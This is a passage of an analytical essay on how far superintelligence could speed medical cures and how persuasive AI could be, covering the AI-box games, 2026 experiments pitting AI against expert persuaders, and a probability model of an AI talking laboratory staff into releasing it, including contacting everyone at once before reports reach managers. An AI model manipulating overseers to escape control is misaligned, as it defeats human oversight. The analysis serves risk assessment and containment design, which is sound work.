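Parallel trials test several treatments against one control group, and adaptive trials drop treatments that fail and add new ones without starting again. Britain's RECOVERY trial began in March 2020 and by mid-June had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. It had plenty of patients and measured deaths after 28 days, so it could get results quickly. Efficient trials still need good drugs to test, though. In a similar American trial for the nerve disease ALS, none of the first five drugs met the trial's main goal.

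The FDA's leaders also proposed in February 2026 that one good trial, backed by other evidence, should normally be enough to approve any drug. The agency has traditionally wanted two. If a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in two. Aducanumab, another antibody against amyloid, had two nearly identical trials. One suggested that it slowed Alzheimer's and the other didn't, so if the company had run only the first, the drug might have looked like a clear success.

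For some infections, researchers can deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to fall ill naturally. The FDA approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because it protected volunteers who later drank the bacteria. Such trials can cut the wait from months or years to weeks, but they are ethical only if the infection is mild or doctors can reliably treat it. British researchers didn't infect their first volunteers with the Covid-19 virus until March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use. Deliberate infection can't speed up trials of treatments for cancer or dementia.

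### Testing outside the body

Tests on laboratory-grown human tissue can reveal harmful drug effects that animal tests miss. In a 1993 trial, the hepatitis B drug fialuridine caused liver failure that killed five of 15 patients, although it had passed animal tests. Emulate, which sells chips lined with human liver cells, reported in 2022 that in a test of only 27 drugs, the chips identified 87% of those known to harm the liver and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones. In 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace much animal testing with such methods, starting with antibodies. This could save months before human trials begin and prevent some later failures, but a chip has no immune system, hormones or brain unless researchers add them. Fialuridine's damage also took weeks to appear, so tissue that survives for only a few days might not have revealed it.

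Simulation has one solid success, in type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer model of the disease in place of animal tests for systems that control insulin pumps, though companies still had to test those systems on people. Scientists understand fairly well how insulin and glucose affect each other, and they can measure both every few minutes.

Researchers now want to simulate whole cells by training AI on what happens when they switch genes on or off. In August 2025 a group in Heidelberg compared several of these models with very simple methods, such as predicting the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one alone, and none of the models did better. Newer models may well beat these methods, but predicting how cells behave in a dish is much easier than predicting whether a patient will be alive in five years.

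### Could a model of the body replace trials?

Optimists can accept all of these failures and still argue that a superintelligence would need few trials. The body obeys physics and chemistry, and a trial is a way of finding out what a drug does to it. If a model could predict the result accurately enough, the trial would be unnecessary. Chaos doesn't rule this out, because the model would only have to predict how patients do on average. Engineers already use simulations in place of some tests. The United States, for example, hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and uses computer simulations to check that its warheads still work.

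But it had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, and scientists check their simulations against the results. A model of the body would need the same kind of checking. Suppose regulators would trust a model only if they were 95% sure that it was wrong about fewer than one drug in 20. If the model makes n predictions and gets them all right, they can be that sure once

0.95ⁿ < 0.05,

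which requires 59 correct predictions in a row. To show that it was wrong less than once in 100, it would need 299. The drugs would also have to include plenty that work. Since most drugs fail in phase 2, a model that always predicted failure would be right 72% of the time and completely useless.

For high blood pressure, many infections and some cancers, researchers could do much of this checking with finished trials. An AI may have already read the published results, so a fair test would use unpublished results held by drug companies. If the AI predicted those accurately, regulators might reasonably allow much smaller trials of similar drugs. A drug with an entirely new mechanism would be harder to judge, because the AI might be accurate about every past trial and still be wrong about that drug.

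Nobody could check a model of Alzheimer's cures this way, because the archive contains no cures for it to predict. Researchers would have to run new trials. They could run all 59 at once, but if each needed 1,800 patients, as lecanemab's main trial did, they would need more than 100,000 people. Much better drugs would need far fewer patients, but a trial of dementia prevention might still last five years or more. *Asharq Al-Awsat* argues that a fast simulation can't reliably reveal late side effects or the return of a tumour, so researchers would still have to follow patients over time.

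The optimists' argument is stronger for later cures than for the first ones. Suppose three generations of a drug each need a five-year trial and each builds on the last. Today that takes 15 years. If the first trial also showed that the model was accurate, the next two generations might need only short safety tests, and the total could fall to six or seven years. For diseases whose outcomes appear within a few years, this would make a cure within a decade conceivable even if the first attempt failed. It wouldn't produce a cure within weeks, because nobody could confirm the model's accuracy that quickly.

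### Where more intelligence would help

| Type of disease | Longest delay | Could more intelligence plausibly remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Single faulty gene in an organ that is easy to reach (CPS1 deficiency) | Making, checking and paying for each custom treatment | Mostly, apart from the payment and long-term safety checks |
| Single faulty gene in tissue that is hard to reach (Duchenne) | Getting the treatment into enough cells safely | Probably, after many laboratory and animal experiments |
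| Evolving target (metastatic cancer, HIV) | Finding treatments that leave no survivors, then waiting to see whether the disease returns | The first part, quite possibly; the waiting only with a proven surrogate |
| Unknown cause (most Alzheimer's) | Finding the cause, then following a slow decline | It could shorten the search a lot, but the first proof would still take years |
| Tissue already lost (advanced neurodegeneration) | Growing new tissue and connecting it correctly | Perhaps for movement; no for memories that left no trace |
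| Remedy without a market (some antibiotics) | Finding someone to pay | No, though cheaper development would reduce the bill |

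## Arguments for and against unlimited manipulation

A persuader doesn't have to wait five years to learn whether a conversation worked, so the delays that slow cures hardly affect manipulation. But the person an AI is trying to manipulate might limit what it can achieve. Nobody has seen a superintelligence try to persuade anyone, so both sides argue mostly from how well people can already manipulate one another.

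### Combining the best persuaders

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, treats persuasion as an ordinary skill that some people learn faster than others. He thinks it would be odd if an AI could invent starships but couldn't learn social skills. It could at least combine the abilities of the best humans, such as Bill Clinton's charm and Otto von Bismarck's cunning. Someone who distrusts charm might still trust a writer who seems to think clearly, and the AI could imitate that kind of writer instead.

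How much an AI would gain by mastering many styles of persuasion depends on whether different styles work on different people. Suppose there are ten styles and each works on 10% of listeners. If each works on a different 10%, an AI that has mastered all ten can persuade everybody. If the styles work independently of one another, it can persuade 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the same gullible 10% fall for every style, it gains nothing by learning more than one. The last case seems unlikely, since the people who join cults aren't all the same people who fall for investment frauds. But the AI would have to pick the right style early, because a listener who has seen through one approach will be warier of the next.

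Alexander also doubts that the most charismatic humans are near the limit. Charisma seems to follow a bell curve, with very few people at Clinton's level. If that were the natural limit, many talented people would have reached it and Clinton wouldn't stand out.

This is a good reason to expect that an AI could persuade better than the best humans, but it doesn't show how much better. It also assumes that success measures skill. If 1,000 equally skilled politicians each had a 50% chance of winning any election, about one of them would win ten in a row, and people would call that one a genius. Famous persuaders have often had help from circumstances too. Rasputin influenced the last Russian tsar and his wife largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and noblemen who didn't share that belief murdered him.

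An AI could also exploit people's inconsistent preferences. Suppose a man prefers a flat by the sea to one in the city, the city flat to a cottage, and the cottage to the flat by the sea. A dealer could charge him £100 for each swap to a home he prefers, and after three swaps he would be back where he started, £300 poorer. Most people would notice, but wording alone can reverse their choices. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students how to respond to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Among students told that the safer programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble. In another group, told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22% chose it. However, these students had no settled view to defend and nothing to lose by changing their minds.

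An AI adviser might have read years of someone's messages, and it would never get tired or offended. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how an AI might gain power, points out that the AI could also rehearse by trying many arguments on a model of the person and using whichever worked best. Chaos may rule out an exact simulation, but a rough one could still show that someone responds to appeals to fairness and ignores appeals to authority. But rehearsal would teach an AI less about persuasion than it does about chess. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won. An AI that practises on simulated people learns what works on the simulation, and has to talk to real people to find out whether it works on them.

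### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky invented a game to answer people who said they would keep an AI in sealed hardware and refuse to let it out. He played the AI, someone else played the gatekeeper, and they typed to each other in private for at least two hours. He offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for keeping him in, but both gatekeepers let him out.

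Yudkowsky then wrote down a set of rules. The AI player can lie and manipulate but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so it doesn't count if the AI player tricks them into typing the words. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking. They can't consult friends, and if they ask for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. The AI player can also meet seemingly impossible demands within the game, such as a cure for cancer.

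In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games he played after people started offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

He therefore won both games in which the gatekeeper had almost nothing at stake, but only one of the three played for serious money. That could easily be chance, since both low-stakes games would be among his three wins 30% of the time even if the stakes made no difference. The later gatekeepers also seemed to him merely curious, while the first two had sincerely doubted that any AI could persuade them.

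Nobody outside the game knows how he won, because both players have to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky's reason is that people would otherwise read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". Secrecy also lets players speak frankly, but it means outsiders can't check the result. A gatekeeper might have given in in order to publicise the dangers of AI, or only pretended to give in. A reader of a later game suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report whether anything like this had happened, which seems a fair compromise.

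*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes that later game. Datawitch, who wrote it, had been certain of winning, but after about four hours let out Ra, a housemate playing the AI. They played for no money and hadn't announced the game beforehand. One commenter had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had won without writing about it. Two other commenters offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could talk them into opening the box.

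Yudkowsky rightly called the results of his AI-box games "strictly anecdotal evidence". If even one gatekeeper lost honestly, people who have decided to refuse and can't imagine changing their minds still can't assume they are safe. But the games can't show how often people would give in, because the players volunteered and some results probably went unreported. The gatekeepers also knew they would be releasing a person in a chat window, not a machine that might kill everyone. On the other hand, the people playing the AI were only human and had just a few hours.

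Another of Datawitch's commenters compares the game to prison, where inmates talk to staff every day and almost never talk their way out. One exception came in 2015, when a worker at a New York prison smuggled saw blades to two murderers who had won her affection, and both escaped.

### What a conversation leaves out

An AI that can only talk may be limited in how well it can manipulate people, because there is only so much it can learn about its listener or do to them. Similarly, a brilliant chess player who starts with half the usual pieces will lose to a mediocre one. Much everyday persuasion is exchange. An employer can offer a salary, and a mother can be hurt if her son forgets her birthday. An AI in a text window has no salary to offer, and the listener can end the conversation at any time.

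Skill can make up for a smaller handicap. The chess program Leela has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without a knight. An AI that can only send a stranger 500 words is severely handicapped, but one that talks to someone every evening for a year is much less so. Alexander imagines such an AI appearing on video as the most attractive person the listener has ever seen.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s suggest how much the effect of an order depends on how it is delivered. Milgram led volunteers to believe that they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks. When an experimenter in the room told them to go on, using a few scripted sentences, 26 of 40 continued to the maximum. When he gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. When two people posing as volunteers refused to continue, just 4 of 40 real volunteers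 reached the maximum. Some volunteers suspected that the shocks were fake, so the numbers probably exaggerate how many people would have hurt someone.

People can also resist manipulation by walking away, sleeping on a decision or asking a friend. Swindlers invent deadlines and demand secrecy to prevent this. Yudkowsky's rules remove the same defences, and his gatekeepers might have done much better if they could have gone home and talked to their families.

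### Mercier and vigilance

Evolution may have made human persuasion unusually hard to improve on. Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* expects AI to surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion, because persuading others helped our ancestors have children and proving theorems didn't. Evolution would also have shaped listeners. Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation, and that without them, listening to others would have done people too much harm for communication to be worthwhile.

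The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier reviewed the experimental evidence in *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and concluded that people aren't strongly gullible. He found that they check a message against what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the arguments.

Mercier examined Nazi Germany, an apparent counterexample to the claim that persuasion has limits, and found that propaganda and Hitler's speeches hadn't won over most people, according to Harkness's (2020) review of his work. Research on Nazi radio supports this finding. Broadcasts increased antisemitic acts in places where antisemitism had long been common, and reduced them where it had been rare. This is good evidence that persuasion has limits, but it isn't very reassuring, because the Nazis took and kept power without persuading everybody.

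Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people exaggerate how gullible others are, but rejects his claim that vigilance makes deception fairly rare and unsuccessful. In 2024, people reported to the FBI that they had lost more than $16 billion to internet crime, which supports the reviewer. Mercier could correctly reply that most people ignore most frauds, but a fraudster who writes to a million people can live off the few who answer.

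Mercier accepts that vigilance may lag behind new challenges, and AI could be one. A long, careful letter used to be a sign of effort, but an AI can write thousands in a minute. An AI could also pass all of Mercier's checks honestly. If it gave a man good advice about his health and money for five years, he would have good reason to trust it, and he would struggle to notice if it then lied to him once about something important. Vigilance probably protects people much better from strangers than from an adviser who has earned their trust.

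### From sums to murder

An AI could easily convince someone that 2 + 2 = 4, because it's true and anyone with four coins can check it. To manipulate people perfectly, it would also have to convince an accountant that 2 + 2 = 5 and keep her convinced while she did her job.

Persuading someone that a policy is good lies somewhere in between, and most experiments test this kind of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports that AI now out-persuades human experts on policy. Many people have thought little about most policies and lose almost nothing by changing their minds.

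Persuading someone to kill a relative is far harder. Love, conscience and fear of prison all discourage it, and almost anyone they asked for advice would tell them not to. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe couldn't find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is surely right, but cult leaders have had much longer to persuade their followers. In 1969, followers of Charles Manson murdered people for him. Most of these followers had lived with him for months or years, taking drugs and seeing few outsiders. So some people will do terrible things for a persuader, but there is no evidence that talk alone could make a randomly chosen person do them.

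There are several levels of ability between a good salesman and an AI with complete control:

| Level | What the AI could do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuader | Match a friend or a good car salesman | It has no friendship or test drive to offer |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | Such leaders may owe more to their times than to their skill |
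| Personal leader for millions | Do the same in private conversations with millions of people at once | Tailoring to each person may add little to tailoring to a hundred or so types |
| Hypnotist | Get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands | Human hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| Puppeteer | Trigger any movement the body can make with the right words or sounds | It would need a detailed picture of the brain and far more precision than sound allows |

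Perfect manipulation has a real counterpart in computing. Someone who knows the internal settings of an image-recognition program can make it label a photo of a panda as a gibbon by changing the photo too slightly for a person to notice. Nobody has a comparable description of a living brain, and there may be no sentence that would manipulate a person in the same way.

The personal leader is the most plausible of the three superhuman levels, because an AI would only have to be as persuasive as the best humans and run many copies of itself. Alexander worries that people will picture godlike hypnosis, find it absurd and dismiss the more modest possibilities too.

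Perfect manipulation also has a logical problem. If two AIs try to convince the same person of opposite things, at least one of them must fail. An AI could therefore be a perfect manipulator only if no equally capable AI was working against it.

### Bribes, threats and forged evidence

People who disagree about superhuman persuasion often have different methods in mind. Some imagine an AI making an argument so good that everyone agrees, while others include blackmail and bribery. By Jones and Bergen's definitions, forging evidence counts as manipulation but making threats doesn't, and an openly offered bribe is closer to a trade.

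Forgery makes even the hardest case more feasible. A woman who would never murder her brother might shoot him if she believed he was about to kill her children. An AI could fake his voice and messages to persuade her of this, without having to change her values. But a call to her brother might expose the lie, so the AI would have to keep her from making one.

An experiment in June 2025 showed how well bribes can work. A writer for Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, set up a bet on whether users could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and thought the users had about a 20% chance of succeeding. They tried threats, cat pictures and daily letters. At the end of the month he gave in, partly because of one user's personal appeals and partly because users had pledged about $4,000 to charity.

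If an AI did this with money from its makers, that would be poor evidence of persuasive skill. But the difference between persuading people and paying them matters little to someone worried about what an AI could get people to do, because an AI that can pay, threaten and forge can make up for most of the limits of persuasion alone.

### One person may be enough

If n people in a laboratory could each release an AI, and each has an independent chance p of yielding to it, the chance that at least one does is

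1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an AI had an independent 0.5% chance of persuading each of 1,000 people to release it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If only five people could release it, the chance would be 2.5%, so a laboratory can greatly reduce the risk by keeping that number small.

The chances don't have to be equal. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 people are immune and the other 50 each have a 10% chance of yielding. The average is still 0.5%, and the chance that somebody yields is 99.5%. The AI doesn't have to know who the 50 are if it can try everyone.

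The assumption that staff members yield independently matters much more. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training makes all of them immune, and a 50% chance that it leaves each with a 1% chance of yielding. The average is again 0.5%, but the chance that somebody yields falls to about 50%. If all 1,000 would react identically, it falls to 0.5%. Colleagues with the same training and warnings probably react somewhat alike, so 99.3% is too high for a real laboratory. An AI could make its attempts more independent by using a different approach with each person.

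Requiring two people to agree helps enormously if they decide separately. Put the 1,000 people into 500 pairs and let a pair release the AI only if both members yield. The chance of a release is then

1 − (1 − 0.005²)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.2%.

But someone who has yielded may start arguing on the AI's behalf, and a trusted colleague can be more convincing than the AI. If the colleague's arguments give the second person a 20% chance of yielding, the chance of a release rises to 63%. The two people should therefore work apart and preferably not be friends.

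*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* applies similar reasoning to political power. An AI could support many ambitious people, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It could also concentrate on a few valuable targets, such as the heads of AI companies. The essay responds to an objection from the writer's friend that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back. It argues that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his opportunity, and that an AI could wait too.

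Pushback can be very effective when targets warn one another. Suppose the AI approaches people one at a time, each has a 0.5% chance of yielding, and 10% of those who refuse report it. If the laboratory shuts the AI down after the first report, its chance of getting out is

0.005 / (0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1) ≈ 4.8%.

If only 1% of those who refuse report it, the chance is about 33%. The AI would do better to approach all 1,000 people in the same minute, before any of them could warn the rest. About 100 reports would then reach the laboratory's managers, but by then someone might already have let the AI out.

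## Experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders

Nobody can test how persuasive a superintelligence would be, but researchers can compare today's AI with human persuaders. The first experiments compared it with ordinary members of the public. By 2026, the human persuaders included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, and the AI was still more persuasive.

### Amateurs and paid amateurs

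Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, paired Americans with either another participant or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for ten-minute written debates. Software chose the topic and gave each side a position at random, so some people had to argue for things they didn't believe. Participants rated their agreement with the debate proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In some debates, the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

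The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. When GPT-4 had the personal information, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the comparisons where one of them did better. The odds in its favour were therefore

64.4 / 35.6 ≈ 1.81,

or 81% higher than even. This tells us how often GPT-4 did better but not how far it moved anyone. Without the personal information, its lead in the 2024 version was small enough to be luck. The humans were also fairly weak opposition, since they earned a flat fee and each debated only once.

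Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave human persuaders a reason to try harder by paying them a bonus when they succeeded. In their main experiment, with 1,242 people, quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers each and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted with a partner, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

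| Answer the partner argued for | Quiz takers who chose it after talking to Claude | After talking to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

People who took the quiz alone got 29.8% of questions wrong. The figure rose to 37.6% when a human misled them and 44.9% when Claude did, so human deception caused about 8 extra mistakes per 100 questions and Claude's caused about 15.

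Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it when it was wrong. Quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one then followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who caught a human misleading them showed no such change. The drop in trust in Claude fits Mercier's view that listeners keep track of how reliable a source is. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which gave people plenty of chances to notice.

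A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall lead over people, although Liu and colleagues had to compare it with the humans from their first experiment. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found AI about as persuasive as people on average, with large differences between studies. These results didn't show how AI would do against people who were good at persuasion.

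### The design of the 2026 experiments

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tried to compare AI with the strongest human persuaders they could find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the work. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

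The first three experiments were about ten UK policies, each presented with a drawback. One was that the country should allow more immigrants "even if it puts a strain on public services". Others concerned the monarchy, assisted suicide, the pension age and a social media ban for under-16s.

When a listener arrived at the website, software randomly paired them with an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in at the time, or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something non-political. Listeners weren't told whether their partner was a person. The two took turns typing, typically for 14 minutes, and the listener could leave after the second turn.

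Listeners answered three questions about the policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100. They compared people who had started with similar scores on the same issue. Suppose two people both start at 40 on keeping the monarchy. One talks to a persuader and ends at 55, while the other chats about something else and ends at 42, a difference of 13 points. The analysis made this kind of comparison across all listeners at once and accounted for differences among individual persuaders and listeners.

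The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers told the models to persuade people by giving them information, the approach that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found most effective for changing opinions.

The human experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. Some came from a separate four-round persuasion tournament for members of the public, and others had debated at world championship level. The debaters each had about five practice conversations before the first experiment. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

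### AI's lead over each group

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points | Humans' own effect, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 | 5 |
| Tournament winners | 5.6 | 7 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 8 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 7 |

The last column is AI's own effect, about 12.9 points, minus each lead. By this estimate, a champion debater moves listeners three or four points further than a random person does, and AI moves them four or five points further than the debater. Scott Alexander doubted that the most charismatic people are near the limit of persuasion. He seems to have been right about typed policy arguments, because AI was much more persuasive than the best humans in the experiment.

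AI moved listeners by 12.9 points on average, 4.6 points more than the debaters did, which makes its effect more than one and a half times theirs. Among listeners who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI for about a quarter of an hour. The 12.9-point average is a better measure of AI's effect, because someone who begins at 45 only has to move six points to become a supporter, and a few people would have crossed the middle of the scale without any persuasion.

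Dropouts could have distorted the result. About 5% of the matched listeners in the first experiment left before answering the final questions, and in the first two experiments fewer left after talking to AI than after talking to a person. If the people who left after talking to a person were unusually easy to persuade, AI's advantage would look too big. AI was still more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues applied Lee bounds, a method that in effect removes the most persuaded people from the AI group until both groups have lost the same share.

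The researchers released their data and code, so outsiders can check the statistics, though they can't check most of the conversations. The institute published 24 examples and withheld the rest, partly because they contain personal details and partly because someone could use them to train more persuasive models.

### Coached humans and a slower AI

The debaters might have lost because they were used to debating in front of judges and had never had feedback on how well they persuaded ordinary people in a chat window. So before the second experiment, the researchers gave them a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what AI would have written at important moments in their conversations. AI still beat them in the second experiment.

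The researchers also limited the AI to the debaters' average message length, 51 words, and made it wait about as long as the debaters took to reply, which was 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI only tied with the coached debaters.

Controlling the length took some ingenuity, because language models don't reliably stick to a word count. The researchers gave each model a new target every day, using the formula

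new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average, p is the share of the conversations already collected and M is the model's average so far. If a model had averaged 61 words halfway through, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. It would then finish with an average of 51 if it kept to the target.

The tie suggests that AI's individual messages were about as persuasive as a coached champion's, and that AI won by writing more and longer messages. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the different groups of humans and AIs. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear remaining difference between AI and people.

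Listeners' ratings also suggest that the AI persuaded people more through arguments and information than through charm or passing for a person. When the researchers slowed the AI down, its scores for strong arguments and for how much people learned each fell by almost 12 points, while its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable fell by only six or seven. Its score for seeming human rose by 7.5 points, even though it became less persuasive.

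The test doesn't prove that claims persuade people, because the limits changed message length, speed and the number of claims together, and any of the three could have caused the drop. Groups that make more claims may also differ in other ways. In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Claude wrote about 70 words per chat and people wrote about 14, but length didn't clearly explain Claude's success. Its use of absolute words such as "completely" and "totally" was a better predictor. That may be because a quiz question depends on a single fact, so a confident tone helps, while an argument about the pension age can include dozens of facts.

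The number of claims predicted persuasion whether or not the claims were accurate. Some models were more accurate than the humans, and others were far less accurate. Listeners had little chance to check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so a large number of facts probably persuades partly by making the speaker seem knowledgeable. This is a weakness in the vigilance that Mercier describes. People can judge a single suspicious claim fairly well, but when there are too many to check, they have to judge the source by how articulate and informed it seems.

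If volume really is the main reason for AI's lead, more intelligence might not increase it very much. The relationship Hackenburg and colleagues used was logarithmic:

effect = a + b × ln(number of claims).

Each tripling of the number of claims therefore adds the same amount. If that amount were 4 points, for example, an AI that started with 37 claims and an effect of 13 points would need more than nine further triplings to reach 50 points, the effect of perfect persuasion when the control group averages 50. That would take over 700,000 claims in one conversation, more than anyone could read. A superintelligence would have to persuade people in some other way, perhaps by finding the one fact that matters most to a particular listener. These experiments don't show how well that would work, because they mostly tested models told to supply information.

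A company worried about an AI's influence over its staff could use a similar handicap as an easy precaution, limiting how much the AI writes and how quickly it replies. The AI would then be less useful for other work, and it would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

### Raising money for Save the Children

People can change their opinions on policy without spending any money, so the fourth experiment involved donations. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Each listener talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to explain what a donation achieves, because an earlier study had found that this kind of information gets people to act.

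AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group, or about 21p per listener, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The June version of the paper reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points, so the exact ratio isn't settled, but AI was roughly three times as effective in both versions.

Listeners also rated the AI higher on all seven methods of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, such as arousing emotion and helping people plan how they would give. The researchers had told the AI to use only one of these methods. It may have used them all, but people who have just been persuaded to give may also think better of the whole conversation and so rate their partner highly on everything.

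Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reasonably objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to real ones. AppcoUK's earlier donors gave an average of about £36.50 each of their own money, while the listeners in the experiment gave away part of a bonus they had just received. Someone who gives up 20p of that bonus after a pleasant chat might still refuse to set up a monthly payment. The experiment does show that AI's lead extends beyond the opinions people report, which many earlier studies couldn't establish.

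### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited the listeners back. For those from the first two experiments, a median of ten months had passed, and AI's effect on their opinions had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had also faded substantially. Listeners from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

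The follow-up wasn't preregistered and included only people who chose to come back, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large drop. After one conversation, most people seem to return roughly to their original views by the following year, perhaps because they forget the facts or hear the other side.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor later forgets the conversation. An AI that persuaded an engineer to release it wouldn't need the engineer to still agree a month later. But a government that wanted lasting loyalty would need the effect to persist, or its AI to keep talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. In the quiz, repetition reduced Claude's lead, but participants' partners were wrong about half the time.

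### Better than the experts, in a chat window

In these experiments, AI clearly reached step 1 of the influence scale, since it beat average people by a wide margin. It also reached step 2, beating the best people, in typed conversations between strangers. Whether it has reached step 2 more generally is much less certain.

Tadepalli argues that the experiments make persuasion easy, because the listeners had agreed to give their attention. Outside the laboratory, most people don't. One campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its AI text messages. If each of those voters had moved by 12.9 points and nobody else had moved at all, the average effect would have been

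0.017 × 12.9 ≈ 0.2 points.

That is a strong objection to using the 12.9 points to predict an election, but a weaker one to the comparison with human experts, who talked to the same paid volunteers and also had their full attention. The canvassers may have lost an advantage, though, because a large part of their job is getting strangers to stop and listen, which the researchers did for them here.

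Communicating by text probably helped the AI as well. People type slowly, and the website slowed the human persuaders further by disabling copy and paste and by not letting them type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers would be faster. Canvassers and debaters are also used to speaking, so a voice or a face might help them, but other experiments found that political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing. An AI can also be given a voice and a face, so any advantage people have in person might not last long.

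None of the listeners knew their persuader. A message from a friend or family doctor can be unusually effective, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the listener already trusts. The experiments also did not test an AI that had earned that kind of trust.

Linch thinks AI's overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of a median person and that of a median professional, well below what the experiments suggest. Much of the disagreement comes from Linch's broader definition of persuasion, which includes building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and inventing new ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI influence in the world than to laboratory results. The nearly 19,000 randomised conversations are much better evidence than a general impression for judging who wins an argument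 in a chat window, but they provide almost no evidence about who could build a political movement.

The experiments also tested persuasion more than manipulation. People easily confuse the two, as Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. The AIs in the policy experiments mostly gave reasons, though their inaccurate claims could mislead people just as lies would. An AI free to invent a personal history, flatter its listener or forge documents might do better, or worse if the listener caught it.

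Step 3 would require an AI to persuade most people on most matters, including things they strongly want to avoid. After talking to some of the best models available in early 2026, 52% of the people who had opposed a policy still didn't support it, even though supporting it would have required no sacrifice.

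## Experiments on what makes AI more persuasive

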